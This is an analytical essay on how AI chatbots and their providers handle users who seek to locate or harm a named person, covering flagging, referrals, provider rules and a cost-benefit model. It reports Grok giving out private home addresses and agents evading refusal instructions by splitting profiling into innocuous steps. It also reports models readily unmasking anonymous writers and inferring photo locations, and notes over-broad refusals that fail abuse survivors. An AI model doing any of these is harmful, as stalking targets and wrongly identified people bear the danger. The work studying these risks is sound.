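# How AI systems should respond to users who want to find or harm a particular person

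## What requests are at issue, and who can act on them?

Some users of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude want to find or hurt a particular person. A user may ask where a stranger lives, write that he is going to attack someone he names, or return for weeks to a wrong he believes someone did him. Most people who write such things will never harm anyone, but a few will, and their targets usually do not know about the conversations.

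The provider is the company that runs the AI system and holds the user's conversations. The target is the person the user wants to find or harm, whatever the user's motive. For example, a brother the user lost touch with thirty years ago and now wants to find is a target.

The public now debates what providers owe to targets and to users. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on weapons information in ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) linked the move to growing scrutiny of AI companies' role in detecting threats of harm.

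### Three kinds of conversation

A locating request is a request for help finding where a particular person lives, works or currently is. For example, a user might give a woman's full name and the town where she grew up and ask for her current address, without mentioning harm.

The danger in such a request is similar to that of doxxing, which is publishing or compiling someone's identifying or location details without their consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. Douglas's philosophical analysis *Doxing* (2016) defines it as a third party's intentional public release of personal information on the internet, often but not always with hostile intent. *Doxing*, a guidance page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, includes the intent to cause harm in its definition. Both definitions require publication, which does not occur when a chatbot gives one user an address in a private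 chat.

Compiling information about a person still matters because, as Douglas points out, the details are often public but scattered or hard to get at, and that obscurity protects people. He distinguishes three kinds of doxing. Deanonymizing doxing reveals who is behind a pseudonym, delegitimizing doxing damages someone's credibility with intimate information, and targeting doxing discloses details that are usually private or obscure, such as a home address. A request to locate someone most resembles targeting doxing, because anyone who knows an address can go there and watch who comes and goes. A private answer to a stalker makes this possible even if nobody else reads it.

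A threat against a named person is easier to recognise but not much easier to interpret. Suppose a user names his former landlord and writes that he is going to break the man's legs on Friday. He may mean it, or he may be writing a story or feeling anger that will pass by the evening. A person makes a threat by saying he will do harm, and poses a threat by behaving in ways that show he is preparing to do it. This user has made a threat, but his message alone gives little indication of whether he poses one.

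A grievance conversation is one or more chats in which a user dwells on a wrong they believe a person or group has done them. Suppose a man who has lost custody of his daughter asks in September for help with an appeal. In October he asks about the judge's other cases and calls her corrupt. By November he is writing that the courts will never put it right and that the judge ought to lose something too, and he asks what time the courthouse closes. Plenty of people with a grievance file an appeal and move on, but this man's messages have escalated. By November they contain a locating request and something close to a threat, although his last question, read alone, is only about opening hours.

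### Why the wording rarely settles the intent

Four people might ask an AI system for a man's current address in the same words. A process server needs it to deliver court papers for a lawsuit. A half-sister who grew up apart from him wants to write to him. A stalker wants to wait outside his home. A woman who left him after years of violence wants to know whether he has moved to within a few streets of her. Asking for a reason is of limited help, because the stalker can claim to be a process server.

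*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react when chatbots limit their answers, defines an ambiguous request as one that could reasonably be read as benign or malicious depending on context. It pairs the same query with both benign and malicious scenarios. One query is about which documents are needed to verify someone's identity. In one of the malicious scenarios, the user is collecting personal information about a family for blackmail.

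*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) applies the same idea to testing models. Each set of prompts keeps the task, type of harm and level of detail constant and changes only the intent, which is benign, malicious or "dual-use", meaning the prompt could serve either purpose. A model should help fully when the intent is benign and within bounds when it is ambiguous. Models often treated dual-use prompts differently after small changes of wording, and a model could have a good average safety score yet handle a single task inconsistently. Two users with the same purpose may therefore get different answers because one happened to phrase the question better. The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers wrote the prompts and so know the intent behind each one, whereas a real user can lie.

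A user's earlier messages are usually better evidence of intent than the request itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Some of that context now carries over between chats in "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes and OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, which it designed to be challenging, safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 16% in long single chats and, on the default model of the time, by 52% across several chats. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still misses these signs. Earlier context is available for the man in the custody case, who leaves months of it, but not for a stalker who opens a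 new account and types one line.

A provider can also restrict information regardless of the user's intent. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that under limits OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even if their accounts show no sign of violent intent. Users can't get around such a rule by lying about their reasons, but it also turns away every honest user. That may be tolerable for the details of an old massacre, but it is much less so for addresses, which people need for lawful reasons every day.

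### Four points at which someone can act

The model can respond to the request, the provider's software can flag the conversation, the provider's staff can read it, and the provider can tell someone outside the company. At each stage, those involved have more information and more power to act, but fewer conversations reach them.

The model replies at once, using the text of the conversation and sometimes notes on earlier ones. In an ordinary chat, it cannot check who the user is. It can help, ask a question, refuse, try to calm the user or point to a crisis line. It can also give a safe completion, which is a reply that helps with the harmless part of a request and withholds the part that could enable harm. For example, if a user asks for a defendant's address, the model can explain how to have court papers served without giving the address. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will be able to end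 a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that the company may pause an account after this happens several times.

The model's control usually stops there. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a commentator's essay, states this division of responsibility in its title. A chatbot therefore cannot honestly promise a user that a conversation will stay private, because other people decide that.

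A flag is an automated mark that sends a conversation or account for closer examination. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses for flagging: classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. These tools can check far more material than staff could, and they can examine an account's behaviour as well as its messages. Like the model, though, they can misjudge what a user intends. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance, and gives this as a reason for having people review what the software flags.

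In human review, the provider's staff read a flagged conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers with restricted access to the user's data examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, or the company can ban the user, who may appeal. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. This begins to resemble threat assessment, in which professionals judge whether a person is moving towards violence against a target and manage that risk. But the reviewers have little more than a written record. OpenAI's account does not describe them interviewing the user or speaking to the family, and the company acknowledges that a dangerous user may never discuss the target, the means and the timing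 in a chat.

A provider makes a referral when it reports a user to police without a request from them. OpenAI does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin, but gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A Florida woman faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas and Anthropic referred her to police (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Brinsa counted two Anthropic referrals within six weeks, with no published threshold for either.

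Police can also ask a company for user data. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Disclosure because of such a danger, without a court order, is called emergency disclosure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. Over the next three months, OpenAI made about seven times as many reports to police on its own initiative as it had received emergency requests in those six months.

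Providers may also notify people other than the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer in advance. If software and then a human reviewer conclude that the user may be at serious risk of self-harm, that contact gets a brief notice with the general reason and no transcript. The feature does not cover threats to others, so a friend of the man in the custody case would not be notified about the judge. But Constantin reported that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

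None of these channels reaches the target, who has the most at stake. In much of the United States, therapists have a "duty to warn", which legally requires them to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Whether providers have a similar duty is a separate legal question. Warning the target can also be difficult in practice. A provider could look up the judge's court to warn her, but for a private person it would often have only a name and would first have to find out where that person lives.

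### Two errors and who bears them

A provider or its model can help or ignore a dangerous user, or it can obstruct or report a harmless one.

The target can be harmed when an AI system helps a dangerous user, and also when the provider fails to report one. Targets never accepted the provider's terms and have no flag or ban to appeal. Some of the harm is permanent once the system replies, since nobody can take back an address after a stalker has it. The failure to report became a public question after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in 2025 and had not told police, according to a CBS News report relayed by oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*.

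The harm from wrongly refusing a harmless user varies enormously. A process server loses a few minutes, but a woman who fled a violent partner may be harmed much more seriously. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) explains that survivors might turn to a chatbot because their abusers' control and social stigma keep many of them from reaching support organisations. Abusers use GPS, social media and access to accounts to monitor them. When a model refuses to help a survivor work out how near her abuser lives, a cautious policy meant to protect victims fails someone who is herself in danger.

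A wrong referral can send police to a harmless person's home. Futurism asked how OpenAI establishes a user's precise location for emergency responders, and how it guards against "swatters", who could use a referral to attack someone by posing as them and typing violent threats so that police raid their home. Ordinary mistakes will be far more common than swatting. A false positive is a harmless person whom a provider flags or refers as dangerous. When the base rate of dangerous users (their share of all users) is very low, even an accurate flag can mark more harmless people than dangerous ones.

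The oracore.dev piece argues that OpenAI should drop the "imminent and credible" test and go to the police sooner. With the same evidence, this would catch some dangerous users whom the current test misses, but it would also send officers to more people who were only angry. Better evidence could reduce both errors, but the provider would have to read and keep more of what everyone else writes.

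## How much does AI help someone find a person?

People could buy a stranger's home address long before chatbots existed. If an AI system only repeats what a website sells for a dollar, refusing to help protects almost nobody and turns away users such as a process server or someone looking for a half-sibling. If the system can find people whom the user could not have found alone, a refusal may keep a target safe. AI can add to an ordinary search by gathering scattered records, matching an anonymous account to a name, or working out where a photograph was taken. It can also carry out the whole search as an agent, with little supervision.

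### Where the information comes from

People-search data brokers copy public records, link them to named individuals and sell the results online. According to Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026), an essay for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), they often charge a few dollars or even cents and rarely run a serious check on the buyer. Violent people have used these brokers for decades to stalk, assault and murder, with women suffering most of the harm, and some now use them to locate public officials.

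Many of these records were already public on paper. But to read one, a person had to know roughly where the target lived, visit a government office and sometimes wait. A broker's customer usually needs only a name, and perhaps an approximate age to distinguish between people who share that name.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this change matters even though the record is the same. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to searches by strangers. The theory holds that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the context it came from. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow can violate privacy by breaking the norms of its context, even if the information was never secret. Suppose a running club posts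 its members' names and start times so that they can find each other. If one member's former husband reads the page to learn where she will be on Thursday evening, he is using information the club meant to publish, but not for a reader like him or for that purpose.

Combining public facts can also reveal information that no single page contains. Chen and colleagues ran an AI agent on a consenting volunteer's public posts, which were mostly about cafes, restaurants and weekends away. The agent inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post revealed any of it.

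In a survey of 60 people by the same researchers, participants rated combined profiles as more invasive than simpler inferences, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into someone's public information is an invasion at all. A rule that protects only facts labelled "private" would not cover the profiles they rated most invasive.

### What chatbots answered when people asked

In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the site gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Ten queries returned a correct, current home address. Seven returned a former home address, and four more included a correct work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok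 gave details for somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names.

Those groups add up to 33, but the article also reports one flat refusal, so either the groups overlap or the "dozen" is approximate. By the article's figures, 14 of the 33 answers included a place where the user could have found the right person. Grok also often gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

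The test shows that Grok would give out addresses with almost no resistance. It does not reliably show how often this would work for the general public, because the article does not explain how the journalists chose the names. Even with a random sample, a result of ten out of 33 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

A few days earlier, Grok had publicly posted what appeared to be the home address of Dave Portnoy, founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports. Portnoy had shared a photo of his vandalised front lawn on X, and another user asked Grok where it was. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that the chatbot replied on November 29 with a full address in Florida. X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views. Portnoy did not confirm the address, although Street View images seemed to show the same yard. A public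 reply is closer to doxxing than a private answer would be. The case is weaker evidence that Grok can work out where a photo was taken, because Portnoy was named as the owner and Grok may have looked up his address.

A chatbot that refuses to give an address can still help the user look for it. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused. Sherman then asked Gemini where else one might find an address, and it described several kinds of source and named particular people-search sites. ChatGPT described similar categories without naming any sites, but listed ten when Sherman asked for them. Sherman never named a target, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have said the same about a particular woman whom the user seemed to be pursuing.

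A later test had mixed results. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, the reporter tried to get their own phone number from five chatbots. Grok refused repeatedly, even when Novak claimed it was a matter of life and death, and Claude, Gemini and Perplexity also refused. ChatGPT gave a number and, when asked, an address, both several years out of date and apparently taken from an obscure public document. Grok's refusals may mean that xAI had tightened its restrictions, but the test was by one journalist and mostly about one phone number, and xAI had not answered Futurism's questions about the earlier results.

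Some systems suggest such searches without being asked. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that after a mother shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family. A stranger shown a similar prompt might search further when they otherwise would not have thought to.

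### Agents that do the whole search

An ordinary chatbot answers from one or two searches, but an agent can start with a name, keep the facts that seem to belong to the right person, and use them to decide what to search for next. Chen and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, giving it only each person's name and main affiliation. Human experts did the same task for comparison.

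The agent's clearest advantage over the experts was the number of facts it found. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of them were correct. The experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct. A version of the agent using GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes.

The researchers then tried the agent on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. The agent took about six minutes per person, and 92% of the facts it reported were right. But half of the study's main participants were scholars, whose lives are unusually well documented online. In the first test, the most commonly exposed facts were about people's achievements and online presence, so the accuracy figures don't measure the chance of getting a correct home address.

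Safeguards depended heavily on the product around the model. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request in the first test, but the same model refused about 3% inside the researchers' agent. Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks. This blocked almost nothing, because the agent split the work into small steps that each looked like routine text processing. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier. Current models are more capable, but it is unclear from this study whether they are also better at recognising the purpose of such a series of steps.

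### Putting a name to an anonymous account

A stalker might want to find the pseudonymous account of a woman who has moved house and changed her number. Someone angry with an anonymous critic might want the critic's name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of search in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

The first test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no name in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent appeared to identify nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge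 these matches by hand.

In the second test, the system started from a known LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers set it to guess only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be right. At that setting, it found 45% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older automated method that did not use a language model.

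Both tests used people who had openly linked their accounts, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would presumably reveal much less. The researchers also say that the models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would. They think AI mainly reduces the time needed, since an agent can do in minutes what might take a person hours.

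A newer study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), gave models a single piece of writing, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews submitted to a machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When the model reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

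A model's ability to identify a writer from their text depends on how much of that person's writing it saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors, and it named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. The risk is therefore considerable for prolific academics and forum regulars, but small for people who have rarely posted. Identifying someone's username also does not by itself reveal their legal name or address. But people who have already written a lot cannot easily protect themselves, because deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models. The models rarely refused requests to identify a writer.

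### Working out where someone took a photograph

For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs in California that imitated what people post online, including selfies and pictures of homes. They asked 13 models and 268 people without special training where each was taken. California law treats a location as "precise" if it falls within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). GPT-5 came that close for 17% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20%, compared with 6% for the people.

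GPT-5 typically missed by about 4 km and the humans by 37 km, but this comparison overstates the model's advantage. GPT-5 gave a usable address for only 78% of the photos, and its distances cover only those, whereas people answered nearly every time. GPT-4o and the Claude models often gave no address. This offered little protection, because they gave addresses for most of those photos once the researchers changed the prompt.

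*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the location. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of them within 1 km and 58% within 25 km, for about 17 cents an image. GPT-5-mini placed 17% within 1 km. Street-view images appear to be easier. The best model in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) placed up to 49% of them within 1 km. These studies differ too much in the photos and distances they used to show how fast models are improving.

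A location estimate accurate to within 1 km leaves an area of about three square kilometres, which in a dense city can hold tens of thousands of people. The estimate is much more dangerous when the user already knows the target and only needs to learn which neighbourhood she moved to.

Shi and colleagues also built a defence that changes small details that reveal a photo's location before its owner posts it. With these changes, Gemini-3-Flash located 4% of photos to within 1 km, down from 26%. The defence helps with new photos, but not with those already online or those that friends post.

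### "It was all public already"

The common objection is that search engines and paid brokers already give out the same information. Harrison Dupré acknowledges this in the Grok article, and Sherman shows that the objection is at least partly right, because Futurism's screenshots credited a data broker for some of the addresses. In 2019, years before ChatGPT, an estimated 2.7 million people in the United States were victims of stalking that involved technology, according to a Justice Department report that Shi and colleagues cite.

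| | Search engine or broker | AI system | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free, or a few dollars | Free in the Grok test; under $3 for a full profile | Little saving for a single address |
| Skill | The user sorts through namesakes and old records | A name and one word were enough for Grok | Measured for photographs; assumed for addresses |
| Speed | 18 minutes for experts compiling a profile | 5 to 21 minutes | Measured for computer scientists' profiles; assumed for addresses |
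| Traces | Search history, and a payment record if the user buys | A conversation that the provider holds and may flag | Not measured |

The objection that AI adds little is fairly strong for the simplest request, because a determined person can probably find an address without AI if a broker's site lists the target. Harrison Dupré replies that the broker sites are crowded and hard to use, and that Grok was remarkably good at checking them against other sources. That is plausible, but the journalists did not have anyone look for the same 33 people with an ordinary search engine. Without that comparison, we know that Grok gave out ten correct addresses, but not how much work it saved the user.

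The objection is much weaker for photographs and anonymous accounts. Brokers sell records filed by name, which are little use to someone who has only a picture or a pseudonym. In Luo and colleagues' test, the better models were about three times as likely as untrained people to work out precisely where a photo was taken. A skilled investigator could do some of this work, but most people would have to hire one.

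Saving money and time also matters more to some users than to others. Someone who wants to unmask thousands of critics benefits greatly if each one costs only a few dollars. A man fixated on one woman may have months to spend on her, so saving him an afternoon changes little. He benefits more from the system's skill, because it may succeed at something he would have failed to do however long he tried.

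The records left by an AI chat may even help the target, because the provider can review them, whereas nobody may ever look at a stalker's visit to a free search site. But someone who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no chat for a provider to review. Older methods also sometimes involved a person, such as a records clerk or a mutual friend, who could become suspicious and warn the target.

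### When the answer is wrong

A wrong address can protect the target but endanger someone else. Seven of Grok's answers gave homes the target had left, where a stranger may now live. About a dozen were about other people. If Grok's address for Portnoy was wrong, it directed more than a million readers to an unrelated household. The people at such an address have no warning, and an angry visitor may not believe them when they say he has the wrong house.

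Most of the documented mistakes have been less serious. Novak asked ChatGPT for another number and got one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reported that a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and shops. The same error would be far more dangerous if the person asking had a grudge.

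Errors are also likely to be more common in real use than in the tests. In Lermen and colleagues' first experiment, every anonymous user had a real identity that the agent could find, and it named the wrong person for about 7% of them. If only 100 of 1,000 real accounts could be identified, and the agent guessed wrongly at the same rate for the rest, it would produce about 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Each name would come with a plausible explanation, and the user would have no easy way to tell the correct names from the wrong ones.

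## How should a model answer a request to find someone?

A model asked to find someone can give the address, refuse, or help the user reach the person in some other way. Providers' published rules settle the easy cases, such as requests for a mayor's office number or a stranger's social security number. Cases are hard when an honest person and a dangerous one would send the same message.

### What the providers' rules cover

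OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Under this rule, a model therefore may not repeat someone's address just because a data broker already sells it. The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* includes nothing about privacy.

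The document sets a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet. ChatGPT gave Novak a phone number and an old address about seven months after OpenAI published this version.

Whether information counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, OpenAI lets the model give details that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and the model should give those of the mayor's office. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. The model should also list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, because agents want strangers to call them.

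Another example shows that OpenAI considers it a mistake to help too much or too little. A user who hopes for a business partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers of everyone at a firm called Acme. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to start the conversation, rather than refuse outright or offer a plan for collecting names from LinkedIn and looking up homes on a property map. OpenAI adopted this refusal style, called safe completion, in September 2025.

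The rule is looser for information the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, OpenAI wants the model to make it, because the user already has the data. The model must not fill in anything missing, so a stalker with an old directory would get a tidier list but no new facts.

Providers also set terms for their users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban harassment and forbid people to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" others' private information without authorization. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans harassment and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. xAI, which now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI, prohibits "stalking, doxing, or phishing" in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) but doesn't define doxing. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our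 Usage Policy* forbids monitoring people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, building profiles based on sensitive characteristics, and using facial recognition.

These terms are a poor fit for honest requests to locate someone. Read literally, OpenAI's terms could prohibit a process server from looking up a defendant's address, since few defendants would authorize the search. Google's could prohibit a woman from checking whether her violent former husband has moved closer, since he is unlikely to consent. Google allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, but ordinary users cannot know in advance whether they qualify. The terms also give targets little protection, because a stalker will still have the address after the provider closes his account.

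### Blanket refusals, stated reasons and warning signs

The simplest policy is for the model to refuse every request to find someone. Users can't persuade the model to make an exception, and all of them are treated alike. But the model would also have to withhold the phone number of the mayor's office, and withholding that protects nobody. A narrower policy, under which the model withholds only private contact details and whereabouts, is close to OpenAI's rule.

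If a model instead judged requests by the reasons users give, liars would soon learn which reasons work. OpenAI recognises the same problem in its rule on political persuasion. If the model tailored its arguments to any user who asked to be persuaded, people could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse, though they can ask to choose between harmless kinds of help. In the mayor example, the model invites the user to explain why they want to contact her so that it can suggest the right channel, but it withholds her personal number whatever the answer.

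A model should give more weight to a user's admission of harmful intent than to an innocent explanation, because people seldom lie to make themselves look dangerous. If a user says he wants a woman's address so that he can frighten her, the model should refuse even help it would have given someone else. OpenAI takes this position on illegal behaviour in general.

Users can also reveal harmful intent by accident. A man might mention that a woman has blocked him, that she moved without telling him, or that she mustn't know he is asking. These details are better evidence of intent than a stated purpose, but they can mislead, because a survivor planning for her safety may also write about fear, secrecy and a man she hates. Warning signs should therefore make the model more careful, but their absence is not enough reason to release an address.

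### One reply for everyone who might be asking

A model that cannot tell who is writing can still consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message. It will tend to give them all the same reply, so that reply works as a policy for the whole group. The best reply is the one with the best results across that group, even if it is not ideal for any single member.

Suppose 1,000 people each give a private woman's full name and home town and ask for her current address. Ten of them mean to harm the woman they name, and five of those ten would fail to find her without the model. An honest user who is refused the address loses an hour reaching her another way. Let that hour count as 1 point of harm, and a stalker finding a woman he would otherwise have missed as 1,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate what matters, which is how many dangerous users would succeed only with the model's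 help, and how the harm they would do compares with the inconvenience to honest users.

| Situation | Cost of withholding to honest users | Harm prevented by withholding | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 990 × 1 = 990 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | Withhold |
| The model also explains another route, which cuts the lost time to 20 minutes | 990 × ⅓ = 330 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | Withhold and explain |
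| A broker lists the address, so only one dangerous user needs the model | 990 × 1 = 990 | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | Almost a tie |
| Honest users have no other route and lose something worth 20 points | 990 × 20 = 19,800 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | Give the address, on these numbers |
| The request is for an official's office number, which takes six minutes to find; the harm is one abusive call, worth 10 points | 990 × 0.1 = 99 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Give the number |

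Let *p* be the share of users who are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous users who can succeed only with the model's help, *H* the harm when one of them succeeds, and *v* the loss to an honest user who doesn't get the information. Withholding the information is better when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *v*.

The broker case quantifies the objection that "it was all public already". If nearly every dangerous user could find the address anyway, withholding it does little good, and the time honest users lose almost cancels the benefit. But if the model also explains another route, the comparison becomes 330 against 1,000 and withholding is clearly better again, so a useful alternative can matter as much as the refusal.

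Providers do not appear to have published what share of requests to find someone come from dangerous people, but the answer does not always depend on a precise figure. With the explained route and the original assumptions, withholding is better if more than about one user in 1,500 is dangerous. Without that route, the threshold rises to about one in 500.

Warning signs change the estimate of who is likely to have sent the message. If the sender mentions that the woman has blocked them everywhere, perhaps 300 of the 1,000 senders are dangerous. Withholding the information then loses the honest users 700 points and prevents 150,000 points of harm. The model should also reconsider the alternatives it offers, because even a forwarded letter would be unwelcome to a woman who has cut off contact.

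The arithmetic has two serious problems. First, it allows many moderate losses to outweigh a few terrible ones. In the fourth row, 990 disappointed people count for more than five women whose stalkers find them. Many people would reject that result, and a provider could reasonably refuse to trade a stranger's physical safety for other people's convenience, however many people benefit. Second, the mix of people sending these requests can change. If one chatbot gives out addresses and its competitors don't, dangerous users will move to it, and a policy that looked acceptable for last year's users will do more harm.

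### The same words from different people

A good safe completion should help an honest user and do little harm if the worst plausible user reads it. A reply can come closer to this when another person or institution can check the user's reasons or ask the target for consent.

A process server and an angry former partner might each write that they have court papers for a woman who has moved. The model withholds her address from both, but it can explain the local rules on serving papers, help record failed attempts, and draft a request for the court to allow another method, such as service by post. It can also suggest a professional tracing service that checks its customers. The process server loses little, because finding people is part of his job and he probably has better tools. The former partner learns about a procedure that would identify him to a court.

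A mother seeking child support from a man who has disappeared has no such tools, so a bare refusal would hurt her more. The model can direct her to a child-support agency, which in many places can search for the father.

**An abuse victim and an abuser posing as one.** A woman writes that her former husband was violent and asks whether he now lives nearby. A violent man could tell the same story about a wife who escaped him and say he only wants to avoid her. The model can help with a safety plan, explain protective orders and how to keep a new address out of public records, and suggest contacting a domestic violence advocate. It can warn that the other person may be monitoring the user's phone, so a safer device may be better for further searches. If someone is outside the house now, the model should tell the user to call emergency services, as OpenAI recommends in a similar example.

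The reply omits the other person's address and movements. The woman may need to know which streets to avoid, and she can't learn that from general advice. An advocate or police officer may be able to find out and to judge her account in ways the model can't. But some survivors distrust the police or cannot safely make a call. For them, the safe completion is a poor substitute, and a provider should acknowledge that.

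A user who says she is adopted may ask a model to find her birth mother. A violent relative could tell the same story to find a woman who has cut him off. Even if the user is honest, her birth mother may not want to be found. The model therefore withholds the mother's current name and address, but it can explain how to request adoption records, join a contact register, and ask an agency or court-approved intermediary to approach her. It can also help write a first letter and suggest asking for medical history separately, since the mother might share that even if she refuses to meet.

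An intermediary suits this case especially well because the mother can decline without revealing where she lives. But registers often work only if both people sign up, and some places have no intermediary service. If the mother is 85, a two-year process may take too long.

A reporter asks whether a city's planning chief owns land near a site the city has just rezoned. The model can help examine financial disclosures, company records, council votes and land ownership around the site, and can draft questions for the press office. These all concern the official's public role, and someone with a grudge against the official is entitled to the same facts. The model withholds the official's home address, daily routine and children's school.

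A reporter's story is sometimes about the address itself, as when a councillor appears to live outside the district she represents. If the reporter already has an address from a source, the model can help him compare it with the district boundary without supplying a new location. Otherwise, he will have to get the address through election records or ordinary reporting.

A harassment victim and a harasser who wants to unmask a critic might each give a model an anonymous account's posts and ask who wrote them. The model should not guess a name. It can help save the messages with their dates, write a report to the platform, prepare a summary for police or a lawyer, and explain how a court might order the platform to identify the account holder. A court can examine the evidence before anyone learns who the person is, and it can reject a request meant to silence a critic.

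A guess could also direct the user's anger at an innocent person, as the wrong matches in Lermen and colleagues' tests suggest. Current models fall far short of this standard, since those Desai and colleagues tested rarely refused to identify a writer. The legal route is slow and often expensive, so a victim without money may reasonably feel that the system protects the harasser. The model can reduce the expense by doing much of the paperwork, but it can't make the platform or court act.

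### The case against refusing too much

Most people who ask where someone lives probably have no violent purpose, and a broad refusal treats them as suspects. Refusing may also achieve little if a data broker sells the same address. People with money can hire a lawyer or investigator, so refusal does the most harm to those who came to a free chatbot because they had nobody else to ask.

A supporter of withholding can reply that these users usually want the address for some other purpose, such as serving papers, sending a letter or staying safe, and that a good answer can often help with that purpose directly. The target also has no chance to object before the model answers. This argument is persuasive when a working alternative exists, but much weaker for a survivor who can't contact an advocate or an adoptee in a country without an intermediary service.

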